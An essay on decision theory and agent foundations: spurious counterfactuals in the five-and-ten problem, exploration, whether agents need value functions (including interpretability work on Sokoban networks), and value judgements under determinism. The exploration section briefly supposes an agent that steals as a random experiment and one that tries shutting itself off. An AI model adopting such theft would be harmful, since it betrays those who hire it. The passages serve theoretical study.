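An agent that ignores proofs about its own action can still go wrong, because it may get the same information from proofs about another agent. Garrabrant imagined an agent and a twin with the same code. Each chooses between the $5 and the $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that they will choose alike, so that taking the $10 pays $10. But by Löb's theorem it may also prove that the twin takes the $5, in which case taking the $10 pays nothing. If the agent falls back on the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, the twin does too, so the twin takes the $5 as the agent proved.

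The chicken rule has several problems. No computer can contain the oracle that Slepnev's program uses, because the oracle answers questions that no program can answer in general. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Garrabrant adds that the rule suits an agent that knows every consequence of what it has proved. An agent that proves theorems haphazardly might prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", and the rule could then fail to block the spurious argument.

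Testing the highest payoff first has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If arithmetic proved that the program won't take some action, the program would assign that action the best payoff on the list, so a spurious proof could no longer make a good action look bad. Soares and Fallenstein show that this works when a program evaluates its own actions, but can fail when it evaluates another program's. They imagine a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1, and a simple program that always outputs Low. A proof-searching adviser looks for that program's best action by testing the payoff 3 first, and it tests Medium before the other actions. Arithmetic can prove that the program never outputs Medium, so it can also prove that Medium would yield 3, and the adviser recommends Medium although High is better.

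### Settling for enough

The problem arises when the agent compares an action it takes with one it doesn't. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that an agent can avoid this by not comparing actions. Suppose an agent will take any action that it can prove pays at least $7. It proves that taking the $10 bill does, so it takes the bill. The statement "If I take the $10, I get at least $7" can't then be true merely because its first half is false, since the agent does take the $10. If the agent's proofs are reliable, it gets at least $7.

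Such an agent can't tell whether it might have done better than $7. Many real agents instead have a default action, which they take unless they find something better. Fallenstein shows that this brings the problem back, because the agent has to value the default too. If the default is to take the $10, a spurious proof that the default pays $1 would lead the agent to take the $5. The statement that the default pays $1 would then be true because the agent didn't take the default.

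### Trying the other action

Another suggestion is that no agent can be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be malfunctioning in other ways too. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

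It helps to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, which researchers call *exploration*. An agent that wrongly expects nothing from the $10 bill will eventually pick it up by chance, receive $10 and correct its estimate. If it chooses between the bills at random in one round out of 100, it loses $5 in half of those rounds, or only 2.5 cents a round on average. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

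Exploration is riskier when an action can't be undone. Garrabrant points out that an agent that tries everything will eventually try shutting itself off. Exploring very rarely would reduce that risk, but Paul Christiano warned in a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) that an agent that reasons from extremely improbable events can end up with strange beliefs. Like the agent hit by the cosmic ray, it might conclude that something bizarre had happened.

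An experiment can also give the wrong answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals only as a random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, so stealing seems worthwhile. If the agent then adopts stealing as its policy, the interviewer sees this in the code and doesn't hire it. The experiment tested only unpredictable stealing, which has different consequences from a policy of stealing.

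### Limits on length

Slepnev's first program searched only for proofs up to a certain length. He later called this limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the description of the world determines it. If the limit is too low, the program may miss the genuine proofs, but without a limit it may find a spurious proof first and stop there.

A more refined version compares the lengths of proofs. If the only way to prove "If I take the $10, I get $0" is to prove first that the agent won't take the $10, the proof should be longer than a genuine one. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes an agent for which any proof that it won't take an action must be longer than the proof of what the action leads to. The agent therefore has a genuine value for the action before it could derive a spurious one this way. Increasing the margin between the two lengths makes the algorithm take more time.

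*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a reason to doubt that length can distinguish real counterfactuals from spurious ones in general. In its example, action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The program takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that this would pay 10. Nearly all mathematicians think arithmetic is consistent, so to an onlooker action 1 seems to be worth 10. Yet arithmetic can prove that it pays 0:

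1. Suppose the program takes action 1. Then, according to its code, arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10.
2. Arithmetic can also prove that the program takes action 1, by following the steps of the program.
3. So arithmetic proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent.
4. By a famous theorem of Kurt Gödel, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So arithmetic is inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

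The program takes action 2 and gets 5. This argument is short and doesn't use a proof that the program won't take action 1. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof of any length exists, so we couldn't detect the misleading conditional by comparing proof lengths.

### Credences about mathematics

All of this assumes that the agent knows either everything that follows from its axioms or only what it has proved. But a person can be unsure whether the thousandth digit of pi is a 7, even though mathematics settles it. Researchers call this *logical uncertainty*. An agent that assigns probability 0.6 to its own code outputting "$5" could calculate how much it expects to get *given that* it outputs "$10", as evidential decision theory recommends.

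Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that knows its code would therefore have to be certain of its action. To find its expected payoff given an action it is certain not to take, it would have to divide by zero. This problem is a counterpart to Spohn's and Levi's objections to credences in one's own options, but here the difficulty is that the agent's credences are too extreme to use.

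In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them before any proof is available. *Löb's Theorem*, an encyclopedia-style page, reports that the theorem became much less important in MIRI's research after that.

An agent can have accurate credences about mathematics and still choose badly. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an agent that is 99 per cent sure of two statements: "If I take action 1, I get 1" and "If I take action 2, I get 5." The agent takes action 2. The first statement is then true because the agent never takes action 1, and the second is true because action 2 does yield 5. Its credences would therefore score almost perfectly for accuracy, even though it gets 995 less than it could have.

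The chicken rule also becomes weaker in this setting. An agent could take any action it gives a probability of 0, but Benson-Tilsen points out that, in one theory of logical uncertainty, this might only raise the probability to something infinitely small. The agent would then rely on the kind of improbable event that Christiano warned about.

### The wrong "if"

According to a comment in the discussion of *$1000 USD prize circular dependency of counterfactuals*, the whole problem comes from using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals. The Idle Argument about the patient relies on a similar substitution. On this view, the spurious proof is valid but proves something irrelevant. The agent was trying to find out what it *would* get if it took the $10, but it proved only that it won't both take the $10 and get something other than $0.

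This diagnosis seems right, but it still needs an account of the other "if". The usual philosophical theory of counterfactuals doesn't help. As Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, it implies that a counterfactual is true whenever its "if" clause is impossible. Whales are mammals by nature and could not be fish, so the theory implies both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave just as they do now.

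Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that some of these counterfactuals are false. No algorithm can decide which formulas of logic are valid, and none can solve the halting problem. Still, it is true that if an algorithm could decide validity, then an algorithm could solve the halting problem, but false that an algorithm could then decide every truth of arithmetic. Mathematicians can make this distinction because they know which other problems a solution to a given problem would let them solve.

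An agent would need a similar way to tell which things depend on its own output and which don't. This looks easy in the example of the two bills because whoever describes the problem has already separated the agent from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant argue that making this separation is most of the difficulty, and that an agent inside the world can't simply observe where it ends and its surroundings begin. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that a satisfactory general method exists. Neither paper contains one, and other researchers' proposed remedies fail in different cases, so agent foundations has no agreed account of these counterfactuals.

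### What has to stay open

Hieronymi's examples suggest that people can be certain what they will do and still decide. The kitchen robot's report of its own output was harmless because the robot didn't use it to compare its options. But in the five-and-ten problem, the agent uses a proof about its output to work out what the $10 bill is worth, which makes the comparison unreliable.

If an agent values its options by proving theorems, its designer therefore has to make sure that its decision stays open. Slepnev's program with the chicken rule keeps its decision open without randomness or any gap in the laws of nature. The decision is open relative to the reasoning that the program uses to make it, because the program's system of arithmetic cannot prove its own reliability and so cannot prove that the program takes the $10. An onlooker who makes the stronger assumption that arithmetic proves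 only truths can prove that it does.

Even this requirement is stricter than necessary in some cases. Suppose a program in Benson-Tilsen's model tests a payoff of 10 first for both bills and takes the $10 in a tie. Arithmetic can prove that the $10 bill will at least tie, so it can prove that the program won't take the $5. The program therefore stores an absurd payoff of 10 for the $5 bill. It still takes the $10, even though its decision is provable in advance.

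Demski gave a similar answer to a reader who asked why people have no trouble choosing between the two bills. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and may conclude that she would have to be blind to do it. That conclusion is absurd, but it doesn't stop her from taking the $10. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes an equally absurd prediction, but about taking the $10.

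## Does an agent that decides need a value function?

Nearly every program described so far gives each action a value and takes the action with the highest one. Even Fallenstein's agent, which accepts any action it can prove pays at least $7, sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. These examples suggest that anything that decides needs a value function, an idea that combines a safe claim with a doubtful one.

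An agent that chooses by comparing its options must rank them. This is almost true by definition, because choosing B by comparing it with A and C means choosing it because it ranks above them. It is doubtful, however, that an agent must rank its options to act well. If it were true, the reply to people who consider value judgements idle would apply to every capable agent, rather than only to those that actually compare their options.

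### Ranking without numbers

A ranking doesn't have to consist of numbers. The three-action program would still output B if its values were 1, 100 and 2, because it outputs B whenever B ranks above A and C. McCarthy's rule for greedy John depends on which of two situations John prefers, not on how much he prefers it.

*7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6*, a programmer's blog post, describes a tic-tac-toe program that works this way. The program looks one move ahead and attaches one of three beliefs to each possible move: "I am going to win," "My opponent is going to win," or "No one is going to win." It ranks these first, second and third, and makes the move with the highest rank. The opponent's winning ranks above nobody's winning because the programmer wanted to imitate a six-year-old, who takes a winning square if there is one and otherwise blocks the square her opponent would win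 on. The ranking therefore seems to reflect which squares to fill first, not which results are best.

An order may not be enough when an agent has to take risks. Suppose the three-action program gets a fourth option, D, which does A or B depending on a coin toss. D is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5, so it beats C, which is worth 5. If C were worth 6, the order of A, B and C would be the same, but C would beat D. To compare C with D, the program needs a measure of how far apart the values are. It could instead store a direct preference between C and D, but it would need another one for every gamble it might face.

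### A program that looks up its move

McCarthy's own counterexample to the doubtful claim is a tic-tac-toe program that ranks nothing. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a programmer can list them all in a table with a good move for each. A program that looks up its moves in this table plays exactly like one that compares moves. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built chess programs of this kind for endgames with five or fewer pieces.

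An engineer can turn the three-action program into such a table. Suppose it has to deal with 1,000 situations, one for every way of giving A, B and C whole-number values from 0 to 9. The engineer runs the program once in each situation and records only the output. Three of the rows might look like this:

| Situation | Values that the original program computes | What the engineer records |
|---|---|---|
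| 212 | A 4, B 7, C 5 | B |
| 213 | A 4, B 7, C 9 | C |
| 214 | A 8, B 7, C 5 | A |

The new program reads the number of the situation, finds the row and outputs the recorded action. It does the right thing in all 1,000 situations, but its memory doesn't include the middle column. In situation 212 it outputs B without computing anything about C. The engineer could change the old program's output by changing the value of C, but the new program has no such value.

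Lookup tables quickly become too large. With ten actions instead of three, the engineer would need ten billion rows, whereas the original program would need only ten evaluations. McCarthy thought lookup was infeasible for chess positions with more than five pieces, and conjectured that any successful program for the full game must compare alternatives. Later tables cover positions with slightly more pieces, but nobody has one for the full game. So a table could in principle replace any comparing program that faces a finite number of situations, but in practice an agent that faces many different situations can't rely on one.

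McCarthy's thought experiment with the ape, whose lever sends a prize through six baffles, relies on the same fact. Six baffles have 64 possible arrangements, and each extra baffle would double that number, so 20 baffles would have more than a million. An ape that had only memorised the right lever position for the 32 training arrangements would have to guess on the other 32, with about a one in 4.3 billion chance of getting them all right.

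The ape could also succeed on the new arrangements by following a short rule. Suppose each baffle either lets the prize stay on the same side or sends it to the other. The ape then only needs to count the baffles that send it to the other side. If the number is even, the prize ends up on the side where it started, so the ape should push it towards its own side; if the number is odd, it should push it towards its rival. This rule works for all 64 arrangements, and a program could follow it without working out any of the bounces.

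A better test would be to replace the prize, after training, with something the ape hates. An ape that predicts where the object will land and compares the results should send it to the rival on the first trial, while an ape that has only learned which lever position goes with which arrangement would send it to itself. Psychologists call this kind of experiment *outcome devaluation* and use it to tell whether rats are acting out of habit.

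### Where did the valuing go?

The engineer's table does depend on the values. To fill it in, she ran the original program 1,000 times, with three evaluations per run, for a total of 3,000 evaluations. Thompson's endgame programs similarly depended on an earlier analysis that worked backwards through the possible positions. In both cases, a different program had already made the comparisons.

A person can also compare the consequences of an action well before taking it. McCarthy noted that training and practice often replace this comparison with an automatic reaction. The woman who brushes her teeth at eleven every night may have weighed the alternatives once, years ago.

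Evaluations can go out of date. If C becomes worth 9 in situation 212, the original program will output C the next time it runs, but the table will still give B until somebody re-evaluates the actions and corrects the row. The main advantage of comparing options when acting is probably that the agent can respond to such a change immediately.

The doubtful claim is still too strong if weakened to say only that valuing must have happened at some point. In a discussion of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ideas, McCarthy imagined a species without a blink reflex, whose members sometimes injure their eyes. Some are then born with the reflex and leave more descendants, until the whole species blinks. The reflex is a good policy and spread because of its results, but no animal ever compared blinking with not blinking, and natural selection isn't an agent that ranks options.

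### Learning from returns

Reinforcement learning has methods of both kinds. In one family, the program stores an estimate of Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It works like the three-action program, except that it learns its numbers. If its estimate for B is 6 and B then brings in 7, it might move the estimate a tenth of the way, to 6.1.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, each action has a score, and the program chooses at random, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. It then observes the *return*, the total reward that follows, and changes the scores like this:

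`change for the action it tried = step size × return × (1 − that action's probability)`

`change for each other action = −step size × return × that action's probability`

Suppose A, B and C start with equal scores, so that each has a probability of one third, and their returns are 4, 7 and 5. With a step size of 0.1, one trial of each action from these starting scores has the following effects:

| Action tried | Return | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in C's score |
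|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +0.27 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| B | 7 | −0.23 | +0.47 | −0.23 |
| C | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| Total | | −0.13 | +0.17 | −0.03 |

Every trial raises the score of the action the program tried, but B gains the most. As the trials continue, the probability of choosing B approaches 1. The program uses each return once and then discards it, so it never stores an estimate that A is worth 4 or C is worth 5.

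The scores record how strongly training has favoured each action, not how good the results would be. They do rank the actions, and a trained program may take the one with the highest score, which a defender could call choosing by comparison. But adding 100 to every score would leave the program's behaviour unchanged, whereas adding 100 to every estimate of Q would make all the estimates wrong. And if A had started with a much higher score than the others, training could stop with B clearly first and A still ahead of C.

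*Actor-critic* methods add a value function to this process. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return from the current situation. The program subtracts the critic's estimate from the actual return before it changes the scores. In the example, the average return is about 5.3, so a trial of A now counts as 4 − 5.3 = −1.3, and the score of A falls immediately. Subtracting the estimate usually makes learning less erratic.

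Once training is over, the program no longer needs the critic. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with one output for action scores and another for the value of the situation. After training, the network always takes the action with the highest score, so an engineer could delete the value output without changing its moves. The value output also couldn't rank the actions by itself, because it gives one number for the whole situation.

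Deleting the critic may not remove all information about value, because the policy and the critic share most of the network. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) shows that value estimates read from a language model's internal states can help train the model.

A value function can also be much simpler than a policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a set of problems where an expert has two safe actions with the same value and chooses between them by a very complicated rule. Two adjustable numbers are enough to represent the expert's values, but representing all the possible policies takes an exponentially large class of rules. This is a good reason to learn values when imitating such an expert, but an agent doesn't need them to act well, since either safe action would do.

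### Acting as if

Someone might reply that the table program has values because its choices reveal them. Suppose an engineer makes another table for cases where only two actions are available, and it gives B rather than A, B rather than C, and C rather than A. These choices fit values of 4, 7 and 5 for A, B and C, but they also fit 1, 3 and 2, or any other numbers that put B first and A last. If the table gave A rather than B but was otherwise the same, no numbers would fit, since A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

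*Representation theorems* extend this idea to choices with uncertain results. In the best known, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, they match those of someone who has credences and a utility function and always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One condition rules out circles like the one among A, B and C.

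The theorem shows that such an agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility. The numbers describe the choices of the three-action program and its table equally well, although only the program computes such numbers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *General agents contain world models*. A theorist may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, for example by assuming it is indifferent to everything, but the agent didn't need to learn anything to behave that way. They add that Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all the options, whereas a policy specifies only the top one. For example, the table's row for situation 212 lists B but doesn't show whether C is better than A.

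People who say that consistent agents have preferences may mean only this, in which case the theorem supports them. But the theorem doesn't help the reply to the idleness claim, because that reply depends on an evaluation that affects what the agent does.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues concluded that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned a *world model*, by which they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use the term for very different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

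Their proof uses a procedure for extracting these probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3, and an investigator wants to find this number by watching an agent. She gives it a goal that involves pressing the button ten times, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

- The door opens at most r times.
- The door opens more than r times.

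The agent has to choose one of these, and its actions reveal which. If r is 2, the probability of at most two openings is 0.38, so a good agent bets on more than two. If r is 3, the probability of at most three openings is 0.65, so it bets on at most three. From the switch between 2 and 3, the investigator can infer that the most typical result is three openings in ten, so the probability of an opening on each press is roughly 0.3. More presses would give a more precise estimate.

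In general, let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

`√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.097 for n = 51 and 0.031 for n = 501. So an agent with distant goals must have learned accurate probabilities. The team also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to have learned any, because it can perform perfectly by knowing only which action is most likely to work.

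They tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and used goals of varying length. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least experience and the shortest goals to 0.031 with the most experience and long goals. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. But these agents had explicit world models, which the procedure did not use. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method and provides no evidence that agents trained without a model develop one.

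The procedure also doesn't find values. The investigator supplies the goals and gets back probabilities. Anyone could use those probabilities to calculate how likely each action is to achieve a given goal. That would be a value function, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent does this calculation. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, including a lookup table with a row for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the harder cases.

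### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it compares anything. Bush and colleagues did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by an actor-critic method that gave it no model of the game, and it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

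The team trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to make predictions from the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

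One set of 200 levels had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The network solved none of these levels when it had to move immediately, but most of them when it had time to compute before moving.

The researchers then changed the network's plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, the network normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity to mark the squares on the short route as never visited, and to mark the start of the long route as part of the plan. Depending on which layer they altered, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, compared with about 30 per cent when they made random changes of similar size. With routes for boxes, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes. This is good evidence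 that the plans help to determine the moves.

These probes read future moves, not values. The team saw signs of evaluation, such as when the network began to plan an attractive route and then abandoned it because it was blocked, but they didn't identify any quantity that measured how good a route was.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer with a network of the same design. They found 59 internal channels whose activity represents planned moves, such as a box on a certain square going right. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and can eliminate that route. If two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Clearing the memory of 37 of these channels reduced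 the share of levels solved by 41 per cent, while clearing 37 other channels reduced it by about 11 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the activity in these channels resembles Q(s, a), because it favours moves that lead to targets and determines which move the network makes. During training, every step reduced the network's reward, so a true value would be lower for a longer route, but the activity doesn't represent length in this way. The network usually takes the shorter route because plans grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one connects first. The team could exploit this to make the network choose the longer route. The network also has built-in biases towards some directions, which can break a tie.

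So this network does compare alternatives and selects the stronger one, much as B displaces A in the three-action program. But no number in the channels corresponds to the 4 or the 5. Part of the network's preference for short routes is in the timing of the process, so a search for stored values would miss it.

Finding information about value inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) looks for signs of the value gradient, which is how value changes with the situation, in networks trained to control a simple mathematical model of a nerve cell. A statistical fit that uses only the true state of the cell accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in this gradient, so a network that only tracked the state would seem to contain a lot of information about value.

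*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) examines robot policies that learned only to imitate recorded actions. Probes could extract some information about the robot's chance of success from the policies' internal states, even when comparing the same moments of the same task. The paper doesn't claim that these policies contain a true value function. In one experiment, a policy proposed several actions, a simulator tried them out, and the probe's readings determined which one the robot performed. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7 to 44.3 per cent. Success also improved on a task with a wine rack, but hardly changed on one with a drawer. This policy can act without comparing its options, but it does better on some tasks when a separate procedure compares them.

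## Which value judgements keep a use if determinism is true?

The three-action program's value function returns 7 for B, and the program outputs B because of that value. Someone can accept this and still deny that the program has judged B to be good, on the grounds that a number in memory isn't an opinion.

A commenter in a forum discussion about designing agents argued that if a program "should" output B because its workings lead it to do so, then a planet "should" follow its orbit because the laws of motion lead it to do so. The planet also seems to have alternatives, since it would be somewhere else if other bodies had pulled on it differently. So if the program makes value judgements, planets apparently make them too.

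### What the planet lacks

A judgement about what to do normally compares options, guides a choice, can be mistaken and responds to reasons. The program has most of these features, but the planet has none.

The program's comparison is a step that an engineer can find and alter. A planet has no such step, even though physicists can derive its orbit from a formula that picks out one path among many, as Fermat's principle picks out the fastest route for a ray of light. Another commenter replied that many different formulas yield the same orbit, and none is a better candidate for the planet's preference. One could equally assign the planet an arbitrary goal and say that it fails to reach it. Formulas of this kind also describe the motion of human bodies, but they don't show what people want.

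A value judgement that compares options is useful only if it also guides action. Suppose engineers land a computer on an asteroid, and it ranks possible orbits by how far they keep the asteroid from Earth. Until somebody connects the computer to a rocket engine, the ranking has no effect on where the asteroid goes.

The planet also can't make a mistake. In the commenter's sense of "should", it should take whatever path it takes. But the program's value of 5 for C is wrong if C would have brought in 9. A thermometer can be wrong too, so the possibility of error doesn't distinguish judgements from other measurements.

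The program does worst at responding to reasons. A woman who thinks the early train is better may change her mind when a friend tells her that it often breaks down. She may also begin to doubt whether arriving on time matters as much as she assumed. The program can't question its value function in this way. Even a version that learns from results can't assess whether its reward measures anything worth having.

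Some people suspect that determinism would also prevent the woman from responding to reasons, because causes would already have fixed her conclusion. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1984), in *'Ought', 'can', free will and responsibility*, tentatively suggested that this idea comes partly from an ambiguity in the word "reason". If someone asks a man why he went to Scotland, he might say "I wanted to see my aunt", which names a desire that helped to cause the trip. He might also say "My aunt lives in Scotland". That could be short for a belief that helped to cause the trip, or it could simply justify going. His belief about where she lives helps to cause the trip, but this doesn't stop the fact that she lives there from justifying it.

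The number 7 is therefore at best a minimal kind of judgement, and the three-action program is not a good model of human evaluation. But this does little to show that value judgements are useless in a deterministic world, because people make judgements with all of these features, and none of the features requires an undetermined brain.

### Could a perfect predictor do without values?

Spohn argues that even a complete description of human beings requires a normative point of view, that of someone working out what people should do. He imagines Laplace's demon, who knows all the particles and laws and can calculate every movement of Spohn's body. To know whether Spohn will be happy tomorrow, the demon also needs the concept of happiness, just as he would need our concept of water to establish that water is H₂O.

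Spohn thinks that psychological concepts involve norms. Psychologists usually explain what people do by comparing it with what a rational person would do and adding a theory of how people go wrong. They use a theory of rational choice the way physicists use frictionless motion. But philosophers still disagree about which theory of rational choice is correct, so psychologists depend on the outcome of a normative dispute even if they leave the arguing to others. Spohn concludes that the demon would have to "have and exercise a normative perspective by himself" to grasp what people mean when they argue about what to do. He allows that much of psychology, such as research on dyslexia, can proceed without these norms. He also allows that a demon might refuse to talk about minds at all, though he finds it incredible that human beings ever will.

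One could reply using his comparison with frictionless motion. A physicist can use frictionless motion to explain how a sledge slows down without thinking that sledges ought to be frictionless. A demon could likewise use a theory of rational choice to explain what shoppers do without any opinion about how they ought to shop. A chess historian can also recognise a blunder in an old game without caring who won.

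Spohn could answer that the rules of chess are settled, whereas anyone who wants the correct theory of rationality has to join the argument about it. That would be a good answer if the demon wanted the correct theory, but to predict and explain behaviour he may need only the theory that people try to live up to, even if they should live up to a different one. So Spohn gives good reason to think that nobody can describe people fully without *understanding* value judgements, but it is less clear that the describer has to make any.

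### Rankings and advice

If determinism is true, rankings of options are the easiest value judgements to defend as useful. An agent that chooses by comparing options needs some way to rank one above another, though a different agent might act well without comparing anything.

Value judgements can also affect another agent's decision when they are given as advice. If a program can take advice and someone credibly tells it that C is worth 9, it will output C instead of B. Similarly, "You should take the early train" can give a traveller information she lacked or draw her attention to a ranking she had overlooked. The advice may then help cause her to take that train.

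Her adviser doesn't know that she is going to take the late train, so he can have a reason to speak even if, as in the original objection, he is recommending something that can't happen. Suppose one traveller in five changes trains on hearing the advice, and each one who does saves 30 minutes. Speaking up then saves 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, far more than the ten seconds it takes. An adviser who knew that she would ignore him would have little reason to speak, although what he would have said could still be true.

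### "I should have output C"

Judgements about the past look harder to defend, because it is too late for them to affect the choice they criticise. Suppose the three-action program outputs B, expecting 7, and the result is worth only 3. It then corrects its estimate with a standard rule from reinforcement learning:

`new value = old value + step size × (result − old value)`

With a step size of 0.75, the new value of B is 7 + 0.75 × (3 − 7) = 4.

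| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 4 | 7 | 5 | B |
| After the result | 4 | 4 | 5 | C |

The next time the program is in this situation, it outputs C. If it could talk, it might report the change by saying "I should have output C." This doesn't imply that it could have output C with its memory as it was. If the powers in James's story rewound the universe, the program would output B again, because B would have a value of 7 again. The correction is useful because it changes what the program does next time.

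The program has lowered its estimate of B but learned nothing new about what C would have brought in. If someone tells it afterwards that C would have brought in 6, it can learn directly from that fact, even though C never happened, by applying the same rule to raise C's value from 5 to 5.75.

The program may also be wrong to drop B. Suppose B brings in 8 four times out of five and 3 the rest of the time. On average it brings in 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7, so the original estimate was exactly right and the program has abandoned its best action because of one unlucky result. Since it always takes the action with the highest value, it may never try B again and correct its estimate. With a step size of 0.1, B's value would have fallen only to 6.6, and it would have dropped below C's only after seven results of 3 in a row.

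"I should have done otherwise" can mean that another action would have turned out better, or that another action was the better choice given what the agent knew. After an unlucky result, the first claim can be true even though the agent has no reason to change how she chooses.

People often take "I should have" to imply "I could have". Smart's account of "could have" lets a determinist accept the implication. If a china plate survives a fall, the determinist can say it could have broken, meaning it would have broken if it had landed slightly differently. He wouldn't say this of an aluminium plate, which would have survived however it landed. The program could have output C in the same sense.

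The philosopher C. A. Campbell wanted a stronger sense of "could have done otherwise", in which a person could have acted differently even with the same laws of nature and every detail of the situation the same. Smart agreed that under determinism nobody could have done otherwise in this sense, but denied that people mean "could" this way when anything practical depends on it.

### Regret for a murder

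William James wasn't thinking about trains when he wrote about regret. His example was a recent murder in Brockton, Massachusetts, by a man who had grown bored with his wife. James argued that a determinist has no comfortable attitude to take towards it:

1. To regret the murder is to call it bad, which means that something else ought to have happened in its place.
2. If determinism is true, nothing else could have happened in its place.
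3. So the determinist has to regret the whole universe that made the murder necessary, which is pessimism.
4. To escape pessimism, she can stop regretting the murder and trust that it serves some greater good.
5. But then people who regret it are in error, and determinism makes their error necessary too, so the world still contains something that ought not to be there.

James saw one remaining way out, the view that crimes and regrets may both be worth having because they deepen people's understanding of good and evil. He called this *subjectivism* and rejected it mainly because of its effect on those who believe it. He had heard a graduate of one such school of thought say from the pulpit that he was willing to sin like King David if only he could repent like David. James preferred a world in which the murder really might not have happened.

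According to Bromhall (2018), Richard Gale complained that James's case against determinism consists of question-begging definitions, and that his case for indeterminism relies on common-sense intuitions about regret. Gale's complaint about definitions could be made against the first step of the argument about Brockton. If "ought to have happened" implies "could have happened", James has defined badness so that determinists can't recognise it. If it doesn't, determinists can say without contradiction that something else ought to have happened. People say that no child ought to get leukaemia without implying that anyone could have prevented it.

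The step to pessimism is also too hasty. A deterministic world without the murder would have needed a different past or different laws, and nobody knows whether that whole world would have been better. But someone who regrets the murder, like McCarthy's greedy John, is comparing two approximate situations rather than whole worlds. In one situation the woman is alive, and in the other her husband has killed her. The rest is left out, so she can make the comparison without judging the universe as a whole.

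Her regret can also be useful. It may lead a town to take threats against wives more seriously, and it might even change the murderer. But James thought that people who have failed to do their best also feel that a real opportunity has gone from the universe forever. If determinism is true, there was no such opportunity in his sense, and this part of the feeling rests on a false belief. A determinist can still judge that the murder was bad and resolve to prevent the next one, but she has to give up mourning the lost opportunity.

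### Praise and blame

Judgements that grade things or people are just as useful if determinism is true. A judge at a vegetable show can praise a marrow without supposing that it could have grown differently. *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (Smart, 1961) treats some praise of people as grading of this sort and contrasts it with blame. A coach grades runners when she calls one faster than another, and she needs those grades to pick a team.

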